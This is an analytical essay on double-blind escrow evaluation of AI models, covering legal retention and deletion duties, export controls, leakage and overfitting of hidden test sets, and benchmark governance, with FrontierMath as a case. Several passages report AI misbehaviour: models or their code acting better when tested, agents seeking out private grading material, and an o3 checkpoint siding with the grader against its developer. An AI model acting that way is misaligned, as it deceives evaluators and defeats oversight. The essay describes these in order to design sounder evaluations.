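An owner can lose protection for confidential information by failing to follow its own non-disclosure agreement. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a US appeals court held that a company had lost protection for some information it had shared under such an agreement. The agreement required the company to confirm in writing within 20 days that the information was confidential, and it hadn't done so.

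Courts judge what is reasonable from the circumstances, so a more valuable secret calls for more care. For weights, an owner should probably be able to show that:

- everyone with access, including the cloud host and other subcontractors, had accepted a duty of confidence with no early expiry date
- the intermediary encrypted the files and limited and recorded access to them
- the owner had checked these measures before depositing anything
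- the contract required deletion, and the owner followed it up

Using an enclave would help a developer show that it took reasonable care. But after TEE.fail, that might be harder to argue if the developer let an unknown host keep the machine in an unguarded building.

Test questions don't fit trade-secret law quite as well, because the law also requires information to have economic value because it is secret. A company that sells private evaluations can easily show this. A charity or government institute may have to argue that its questions are valuable to others, since a developer could train on them and advertise a better score.

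### When the law requires deletion

Some tests contain personal data, such as medical records or real users' conversations. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an evaluator that decides why and how to use such data is the controller, and an intermediary that handles it on the evaluator's instructions is a processor. Under Article 28, their contract must require the processor to delete or return all the personal data at the end of the service, whichever the controller chooses, and to delete any remaining copies. The model's weights may also have to be deleted or returned, because the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous.

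That part of Article 28 makes an exception only for storage that EU or member state law requires. A US court order does not qualify, so a European intermediary that received one could have to choose which law to break, unless the controller had its own grounds for keeping the data. The GDPR lets a controller refuse a person's erasure request where it needs the data for legal claims.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets a separate rule for authorities. They must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The rule is useful for a government body that tests models, but it sets no deadline for deletion, so an authority that expected to take enforcement action could reasonably keep its evidence for years.

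The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop face recognition, to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and any models or algorithms built with the improperly used data. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

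These orders relied on sworn statements, compliance reports and the threat of penalties, not on technical proof. They resemble a certificate of destruction, but with much more severe consequences for lying. If the FTC made a similar order against an AI developer, the developer would probably also have to have any copy held in escrow deleted.

### When the law requires keeping

Anyone in the United States who is in a lawsuit, or can reasonably expect one, must preserve relevant evidence. In practice this means issuing a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved because it didn't take reasonable steps, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss has harmed the other side, the court may order whatever is needed to cure the harm. It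 can tell the jury to assume the information was unfavourable, or decide the case outright, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

An intermediary that isn't a party to the case usually has no duty to preserve material until it receives a subpoena or court order. But a party must preserve material under its control, which can include files it has a legal right to demand from someone else. A clause that lets the developer recall its deposit could therefore extend the developer's litigation hold to the escrow's copy, which is another reason to omit it.

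Government intermediaries have further duties. The Federal Records Act forbids US agencies to destroy records except under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public, but it doesn't allow them to delete that information. An agency that wanted to promise prompt deletion would first have to establish which parts of a test were federal records and how long it had to keep them.

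Professional rules also favour keeping records. Auditors of companies listed in the United States must keep their working papers for seven years, with enough detail for another experienced auditor to understand the work. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, calls for records detailed enough to repeat the test where possible. The seven-year rule is for financial audits, but an accounting firm or accredited laboratory that ran an escrow would probably be reluctant to delete everything on the day of the test.

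### The OpenAI preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their models, and other publishers later joined. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve ChatGPT's logs, which could show the chatbot reproducing their work. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles.

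Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would do so without a court order. *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

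Wang refused OpenAI's request to reconsider, and OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he accepted the inference that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of the API. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API records within 30 days, but under the order it had to keep them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which the court excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or ChatGPT Edu.

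Customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers and so had nothing to preserve. An evaluator who tested a model through the ordinary API that summer would have left records that OpenAI could no longer delete on schedule. If zero data retention worked as OpenAI described, the same test under that arrangement would have left no records.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general preservation duty. The parties agreed to it in October, with effect from 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving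 the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were. Its ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) didn't change.

In its October update, OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September 2025. The data starts before the order was issued, presumably because chats from April were still in their 30-day waiting period when the order arrived. If a company promises to delete data within 30 days, a court can therefore still order it to preserve up to 30 days of material.

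In January 2026 Stein also upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) calls a significant victory for the publishers. In March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Removing identifying details protects users fairly well, but it wouldn't protect an evaluator, who needs to keep the test questions themselves secret.

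In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, continued deleting after the May order, and therefore had to replace more than a million conversations in the 20-million sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also count compression as destruction, because it made tens of billions of logs unsearchable. OpenAI answered in August that the motion mischaracterised events and attacked routine practices, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

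The order became so broad partly because OpenAI told the court that it couldn't pick out the relevant chats, though the publishers say it had tools for searching its logs all along. An escrow that kept each evaluation's files separate could offer to preserve only the files relevant to a case.

### How can an escrow avoid the conflict?

The obvious remedy is for the intermediary to hold as little as possible. If the files are readable only inside an enclave, its staff have only encrypted copies to hand over. But a court could still order the intermediary to change its software to preserve data from the next test. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a US court ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start preserving visitor information that passed through its servers' memory, although the site had chosen not to log it.

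A general policy of deleting data promptly, adopted for good security reasons, puts an intermediary in a strong position, but an intermediary that adopts the policy after hearing of a likely lawsuit may appear to be destroying evidence.

Rule 37(e) suggests a better solution, which is to decide in advance who keeps each item. The escrow's weights and questions are duplicates. If the owners keep the originals, and the commitments show that the files match, a court can still get the same evidence from the owners after the escrow deletes its copies. A litigation hold can then apply to each owner, who already knows its own secret.

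| Material | Who keeps it for the agreed period | What the intermediary keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference code | Developer | The commitment |
| Questions, answer key and grading rules | Evaluator | The commitment |
| The model's answers and grades | Evaluator, if the agreement allows it | The commitment |
| Score | Both sides | The signed result |
| Contract, approvals and attestation | Both sides | A copy |

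The model's answers are the hardest material to make rules for, because the test creates them and neither side has an original. The developer may not want the evaluator to keep them. But if nobody keeps them, a person harmed by the model might never find out that it gave a dangerous answer in testing, and a developer could use quick deletion to get rid of an embarrassing record. One compromise is to store the answers encrypted for a fixed period, with the key split so that neither side can read them alone. A court could still obtain them, but an ordinary leak would not reveal them.

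The retention period has to be long enough to settle disputes about the score. For example, the parties could allow 30 days for challenges and then require the intermediary to delete everything except the items in the last column. The contract should also require the intermediary to tell both owners immediately, where the law allows, if it receives a subpoena or preservation order. The owners could then ask the court for a narrower order or for supervised inspection instead of copies. Supervised inspection has a precedent in the OpenAI case, where the publishers' experts had to examine training data on OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco.

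### When weights cross a border

The parties to a contract can choose which country's law and courts will settle a dispute, but their choice doesn't bind the authorities of other countries. Moving data abroad may not protect it either, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored overseas. An intermediary in Europe that rents machines from an American cloud company could therefore face demands under both European and US law.

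Export control is a separate problem, and the US rules changed twice in 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export controls on model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule would have barred companies from exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models to countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a favoured group of countries could have stored the weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. An independent escrow based outside those countries couldn't have accepted such a model.

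The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. But the rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The department rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the special export classification for weights.

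As of early December 2026, the US has no export category specifically for model weights. General restrictions still apply, such as those on embargoed countries and listed companies, and the government has also acted against a single developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

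The letter also treated use through an API as an export. Mayer Brown calls this new, because the same department had concluded in three published opinions that remote access to software wasn't an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Under the letter's interpretation, a foreign evaluator might have needed a licence even if it received only the model's answers from an enclave.

The department withdrew the requirement at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post that this followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the requirement. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the letter had needed no review by other agencies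 (S&P Global, 2026), so the department could send another just as suddenly.

Since 2016, US export regulations have not counted sending properly encrypted technology abroad as an export, provided that only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries. Giving a foreign recipient the key can still require a licence if giving them the technology itself would. The regulations weren't written for enclaves, and it is unclear how they apply when the only holder of the key is a sealed machine abroad whose contents nobody there can read.

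The November rule could also affect where an escrow gets its hardware. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for companies based in the United States or owned by a US parent are exempt, subject to reporting conditions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute was the second evaluator in the Gemini pilot, and if Singapore wanted to build its own neutral test centre, its supplier would probably need a licence first.

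Another part of the rule concerns data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An NVIDIA H100 has about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 processors

An escrow that tested a Chinese developer's model on eight processors would be far below this threshold. However, the threshold counts all such use across a data centre and any linked data centres, so a large cloud host could already exceed it because of its other customers.

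Before anyone uploads weights, the parties should agree on which country the machine will be in, who will own the host and which nationalities will have access. The contract also needs a clause covering any licence requirement imposed during a test. The safest default is to stop the run and destroy the keys, unless a court or the government has ordered the intermediary to keep them.

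## What can a sealed test fail to show, and what can it still leak?

Even if an intermediary deletes everything it promised to delete, the result remains, and every result reveals a little about the hidden questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A model can get any number from 0 to 1,000 right, which makes 1,001 possible scores, so one score carries at most

log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits

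If yes and no are equally likely, the answer key holds 1,000 bits, so recovering all of it from scores alone would take at least about 100 scores.

The real number is higher because scores bunch together. A model that guesses at random will almost always get between 450 and 550 right, so its score carries only about 6 bits. The crudest method is to change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which takes about 1,000 runs. Questions with four options hold 2 bits each, which doubles the minimum to about 200 scores. Open-ended questions are safer still, since a score shows only how many answers were right, not what the right answers are.

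A dishonest developer in an escrow evaluation could inflate its score using only a list of yes-or-no results, without ever seeing the questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack of this kind on competitions. An entrant submits many lists of random answers, keeps the lists that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. In an escrow, the developer could deposit models that choose each answer at random, using the question's text as the source of randomness. With 100 such models and 1,000 questions, the vote should score about 57%, although it would still get only 50% on new questions.

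Publishing scores as whole percentages wouldn't help much, because Blum and Hardt's proof covers any score accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, that is about 3 percentage points.

### Two ways to give away less

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin η:

- if the new score is above the previous best + η, publish it, rounded to the nearest η
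- otherwise, publish the previous best again

With the Ladder, most of the random lists in the attack return no new information. Under ordinary scoring, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The same change raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

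The Ladder assumes each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. An escrow could handle this by identifying the company behind each deposit, including its subsidiaries.

The Ladder has a worse problem in safety tests, because it reports the best result so far. If a developer's new model is less safe than its last one, the Ladder repeats the old score. That is fine for a competition, but a regulator needs the score of the model the developer is about to release.

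*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different defence, the reusable holdout. The developer measures its model on a public practice set and asks whether the result holds up on the hidden set. If the two scores are close, the developer learns only that they are close, which is one bit of information. If they differ, it gets the hidden-set score with random noise added. After the scores differ too many times, the system stops answering. This method requires the public and hidden questions to be equally hard, and ARC Prize's conflicting accounts of its own two sets suggest that this is difficult to achieve.

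Dwork and colleagues also show why short answers are safer. Let β be the chance that the hidden test misjudges one model, chosen in advance, by more than some margin. If the developer has since learned k bits about the test, the chance that the test misjudges its next model is at most

2ᵏ · β

With 10,000 questions and a margin of 5 percentage points, β is at most about 4 × 10⁻²². Forty pass-or-fail answers raise this limit to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible. Forty exact scores can carry about 530 bits, which is too many for the formula to give any guarantee.

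### Does overfitting happen in practice?

These are worst cases, and the evidence from competitions is more reassuring. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes public scores as a remarkably good guide to the final order, even though many thousands of teams may enter one competition. One possible explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that entrants in effect apply the Ladder to themselves by using the public score only to check whether their latest attempt is well ahead of their previous best.

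I would be cautious about applying this to private AI tests.

 

Kaggle's final ranking uses separate data, so an entrant gains nothing by overfitting to the public score. An AI developer wants to advertise the test score itself, and so can benefit from overfitting to it. Private AI tests can also be much smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) says that machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items. ARC Prize's private ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 puzzles.

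A developer can also inflate its score without learning anything about the questions, by testing many models and announcing only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Chatbot Arena didn't require developers to publish every result.

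The researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer could still have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, but the experiment with identical copies is still convincing.

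The same thing would happen with a sealed test. Suppose a developer deposits 27 equally good models that each average 70% on tests of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 73%. Real variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. An escrow could easily do this because it already has to approve every run. It would record each model's fingerprint before the run and keep the record after deleting the model. The limit should apply to the developer's total number of runs on a set of questions, because a limit of three at a time could still allow hundreds over a year.

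Once a developer has used up its runs, the evaluator needs new questions. MLCommons built its safety benchmark, AILuminate, with reserve prompts so that it could rotate them. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) cites an assessment of 26 benchmarks in which AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity and the median was 5. MLCommons has an obvious interest in that comparison. AILuminate also relies on a stock of 24,000 prompts written by people, which few evaluators can afford.

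### Are the hidden questions any good?

A signed score can prove that a model got 83% on a particular file of questions, but not that the questions were sound. Rajore and colleagues' random check, in which an auditor opens 100 committed questions, is one remedy. Their other proposal doesn't show the auditor any questions. The auditor writes a program

Audit(M, w, x, l)

where M is the model's architecture, w its weights, x the questions and l the answers. The sealed system runs this program just as it would run a test, and Rajore and colleagues point out that the output can be as little as a pass or a fail.

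A program like this could find duplicate questions, or confirm that every reference solution in a coding test passes the hidden checks. It would have missed the main fault in SWE-bench Pro, where the checks required something the instructions never mentioned. The reference solutions met that requirement, so they would have passed. A language model inside the enclave could read each task and count the suspicious ones, but everyone would have to trust that model's judgement. Rajore and colleagues accept that their audits may miss problems.

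Neither method shows whether a test measures the ability it is named for. A cyberattack test could consist entirely of sound questions and still be a poor guide to whether a model could carry out an attack. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators who can't publish a dataset to explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps to publish some invented examples. That would help outsiders judge a sealed test with little risk of exposing the real questions.

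ISED also asks for a confidence interval with nearly every score. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval for similar questions runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may be no better. Signing the score doesn't narrow that interval, though it may make the score look more exact than it is.

Grading mistakes are harder to catch in a sealed test. Many evaluators use a language model as the judge, and ISED warns that such a judge can make systematic errors, for example when it counts how often a model refuses a request. People usually check the grading by reading some of the answers. Nobody can read them if the enclave releases only a total and then shuts down, so the evaluator should inspect a sample of grades before agreeing to deletion.

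### Is the tested model the one people use?

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena gave no guarantee that the version it ranked was the one available through the developer's API. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol provides that guarantee by tying the score to a fingerprint of the weights and having the customer's enclave reject any others. This works only while the weights stay the same, and developers often train a model further or compress it after a test.

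Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL*M to produce a signed record of each step in these changes, with fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. A customer could follow the records from the tested model to the one in use. But a record of further training proves only that the training took place. The new model may behave quite differently from the tested one, so somebody still has to decide whether it needs another test.

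Customers also use more than the weights. A commercial model usually comes with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation. It may also have filters that block some requests or answers, and tools such as web search. Removing a filter can turn a refusal into a dangerous answer even if the weights stay the same. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that auditors tend to examine models in isolation rather than as people use them.

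The commitment should therefore cover every part of the system, preferably with a separate fingerprint for each:

h(weights), h(code and settings), h(system prompt), h(filters), h(tools)

Separate fingerprints show which part of the system has changed. With a single fingerprint, correcting a typo in the system prompt would look the same as replacing the model. The parties could agree beforehand that a new system prompt requires a short re-test on public questions, while new weights require another sealed run. They should also record anything the developer switched off for the test, since a dangerous-capability test may deliberately leave out the filters.

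Some tools can't have a useful fingerprint. A search tool's code may stay the same while the web pages it finds change every day. The evaluator can test the model with a saved copy of the pages, but the score will then apply only to that copy.

Matching fingerprints don't guarantee matching behaviour either. Software can easily detect that it is running on a sealed machine, because the machine has no network connection and runs unusual software. If the evaluator can't read all the inference code, that code could make the model behave better in the enclave than in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions during tests. Serving customers from an enclave with the same code would make this harder. Comparing the model's answers to harmless prompts in the enclave and in ordinary use is easier, but it would miss a difference that appears only on dangerous requests.

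### What doesn't fit in a sealed run?

A fixed set of questions suits an enclave well, because both sides can approve all the code beforehand and nobody has to intervene during the run. But a skilled tester trying to get round a model's safeguards writes new prompts to exploit weaknesses in its earlier answers, so the developer can't approve those prompts before the run.

An encrypted chat session with the enclave would allow this kind of probing, and Schnabl and colleagues' design already provides one for customers. However, a chat session reveals far more information than a score. A thousand answers of 3,000 characters each contain about 3 megabytes, while a score on 1,000 questions contains 10 bits. With enough answers, somebody could train a passable imitation of the model, so the developer would want to limit how many the tester receives.

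Evaluators also need to read transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a task, because a model that cheats can get the same score as one that solves the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating. Reading them takes a lot of work. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises in the summer of 2026 and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how a group of AI agents had exchanged messages.

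An AI monitor inside the enclave could pick out suspicious transcripts for the evaluator to read. The developer may still object, because transcripts often contain the model's private reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using other software, are the hardest to test this way. They may need a browser, a code library or another computer to attack, and an enclave blocks the network. The evaluator can put copies inside, but both sides then have more software to check. The pilot's method of approving hidden code doesn't help, because it checks code before the run and an agent writes new code as it works.

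METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test have also sought out private grading material, so an escrow has to hide that material from the model as well as from its developer. The simplest precaution is to keep the answer key and grading code in a separate enclave that the agent can't reach. The agent's enclave would receive only the task, and grading would start after the agent had stopped.

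Even a well-run test of the finished model may come too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, argues that signs of this may appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

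This shows that versions from the same run can differ a lot, though here the behaviour became more common instead of disappearing. An escrow could test several versions in turn, and Apollo suggests running such tests on machines that the developer controls, with limits on how much data can leave. But Apollo also wants to review how the developer responded to warning signs during training, which requires documents and interviews. Apollo hopes to carry out these reviews itself, so it has an interest in concluding that they are needed.

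### What can anyone appeal after deletion?

After the intermediary has deleted both deposits, settling a dispute depends on what the two owners kept and whether the fingerprints match. Some complaints can be settled without a new run.

| Complaint | What has to survive | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediary tested the wrong model or questions | Both fingerprints and the signed result | Compare them with the owners' files |
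| The evaluator graded answers wrongly | The questions, the model's answers and the grades | A referee grades a sample again |
| Some questions were faulty | The questions, with a commitment and a grade for each | A referee removes them and recalculates the score |
| The score was luck | The settings and the number of attempts | Run the test again |
| Somebody broke into the enclave | The attestation, including firmware versions | Run the test again on another machine |
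| The developer tried many versions | The log of all runs | Count the entries |

A developer that has seen neither the prompts nor the answers, like Google in the Gemini pilot, can't point to a particular mistake when it complains about grading or faulty questions. It can only say that the score seems too low. The agreement should therefore name a referee in advance, independent of both sides, who may open some of the questions.

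The referee wouldn't need to see the whole test. Suppose the developer suspects that the evaluator wrongly marked many of its model's answers as failures. If 10% of the failures are mistakes, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that the grading was mostly fair. The referee would have seen 50 questions, and the evaluator might want to retire them.

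A new run may not settle whether an earlier result was right, because many models choose their words partly at random. For this reason, the scores of Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model differed by up to 4 percentage points. The parties need to decide before the first run how large a difference would overturn a result. They can reduce this variation by recording the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, although different hardware may still produce slightly different answers. A new run also releases another score, so it should count towards the developer's limit.

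If someone later finds a flaw in the chip, the attestation can help show whether it affected the test. Trask and colleagues explain that the key that signs an attestation is tied to the firmware's security version, so a machine can't attest to a newer version than it has. A reader can then check whether the machine already had the fix. This check doesn't help with a flaw like TEE.fail, which an attacker can use to sign false attestations on fully updated machines. In that case the custody records, such as camera footage and the names of people who had access, would be better evidence.

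A minimum record therefore needs the fingerprints, the attestation, the log of runs and the signed result. ISED's advice adds:

- what the test was for and how it worked
- the exact version and settings of the model
- the uncertainty in the score
- any conflicts of interest

None of this reveals any test questions or model weights, so the parties can publish nearly all of it. The model's answers are more sensitive, and an escrow can keep them encrypted until the period for complaints ends, or longer if the law requires it.

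ISED also says that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to make their models safer. A double-blind test makes these findings hard to share, because the exact prompt that caused a failure is one of the evaluator's secrets. The evaluator could instead write new prompts that cause the same failure and give those to the developer.

The agreement also has to say what happens if one side can't produce its original file. An evaluator may have lost an old version of its test, or a developer may have deleted a model it no longer sells. Under a reasonable rule, the score would stand if the side that complained lost its file, and the intermediary would mark the score as unverifiable if the other side lost its file. Without such a rule, a party that expected to lose a dispute would have a reason to delete its own copy.

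## Who could run such a service, and why would developers agree?

Even when a test runs inside an enclave, somebody has to rent and guard the machine, check who the depositors are, keep the log of runs, appoint a referee and answer any subpoena. No organisation seems to offer all of this as a regular service for leading language models, but several already do part of it.

### Five candidates

Government AI institutes have tested many leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). A government can also vet staff and guard buildings to a standard few charities could afford. But these institutes write their own tests, so an institute that held both the model and the test set would often be the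 evaluator as well as the intermediary.

Government evaluators follow their governments' priorities. In 2025 the US government refocused its Center for AI Standards and Innovation on national security, including the search for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to deposit its weights there, and an American developer might hesitate to send its weights to a foreign government.

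Nonprofit auditors are easier for the public to trust, but they have fewer resources. AVERI was set up to write standards for audits and didn't plan to perform them, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI then tested Gemini, using Google's cloud because it has no secure data centre of its own. Like the government institutes, AVERI and METR are mainly evaluators, so they would need to give up that role in any test where they acted as the intermediary.

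MLCommons has worked on both sides of the problem. It keeps reserve prompts for AILuminate and runs MedPerf for hospitals. Its members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which limits its independence from the industry, though no single developer controls it. It would also have to rent machines to run the service.

Cloud companies have the guarded buildings, processors and enclave software, but they lack independence. Google develops its own models, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. A developer might have to deposit its weights with a competitor, or an evaluator might have to send its questions to one of the developer's shareholders.

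BeeKeeperAI already sells a commercial escrow service for medical AI called EscrowAI, which runs a developer's encrypted algorithm on a hospital's encrypted data inside an enclave. This is very close to an escrow evaluation, and a company that depends on fees from both sides has good reason to stay neutral. But medical models are usually much smaller than leading language models, and a small company would be an attractive target for thieves.

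| Candidate | Independence | Ability to secure leading models' weights | Legal exposure | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Good towards developers, weaker towards its own government | Potentially the best | Public-records rules can forbid prompt deletion | Experienced staff, but competing duties |
| Nonprofit auditor | Good if developers don't fund it | Weak without a rented data centre | Couldn't pay for a leaked model | Small |
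| Standards consortium | Shared among competing members | Weak without a rented data centre | Couldn't pay for a leaked model | Good at running tests, less experienced with large models |
| Cloud company | Poor where it owns or invests in a developer | Strong | Can pay damages, but receives many government demands for data | Large |
| Commercial escrow | Good if no single customer dominates | Unproven for leading models | Depends on its insurance and liability cap | Small, but built for this work |

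The table is based more on judgement than measurement, because none of the five has held a leading developer's best model for an outside test. It suggests dividing the work. A cloud company with no stake in the developer could host the sealed machine, while a consortium or an escrow company kept the log and appointed the referee. The evaluator would supply only the questions. But each extra organisation would require another contract, and legal agreements were already a bottleneck in the Gemini pilot.

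### FrontierMath and the problem of a paying developer

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Epoch announced it in November 2024 as a test that developers couldn't have trained on. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. A month later, Fortune (2025) called what had since emerged "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

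OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's math benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that nobody had said so publicly until the day o3 was announced, when a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. That version didn't mention that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions.

Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

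Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in a reply to the LessWrong post that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. It later acknowledged that its contract would have let it tell all of them that an AI company was paying.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. Several readers told him to get the promise in writing. Others raised the better objection that OpenAI could benefit without breaking this promise. It could run the test on many small experimental models and pursue whichever methods scored best. An escrow that limited the number of runs would prevent this.

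The remedy was a holdout, a group of problems that OpenAI couldn't fully see. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch's plan was to give OpenAI the text of 50 problems without the solutions. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI gives the later division:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems OpenAI has with solutions | Problems held out from OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the first group | Its score on the held-out group |
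|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 (solutions only) | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 28 | 20 (text and solutions) | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its model should have done better on the problems in the first group. It did on Tiers 1–3, but on Tier 4 the gap went the other way, and Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. The test isn't very sensitive, though. For Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the gap is about

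√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 7.6 percentage points

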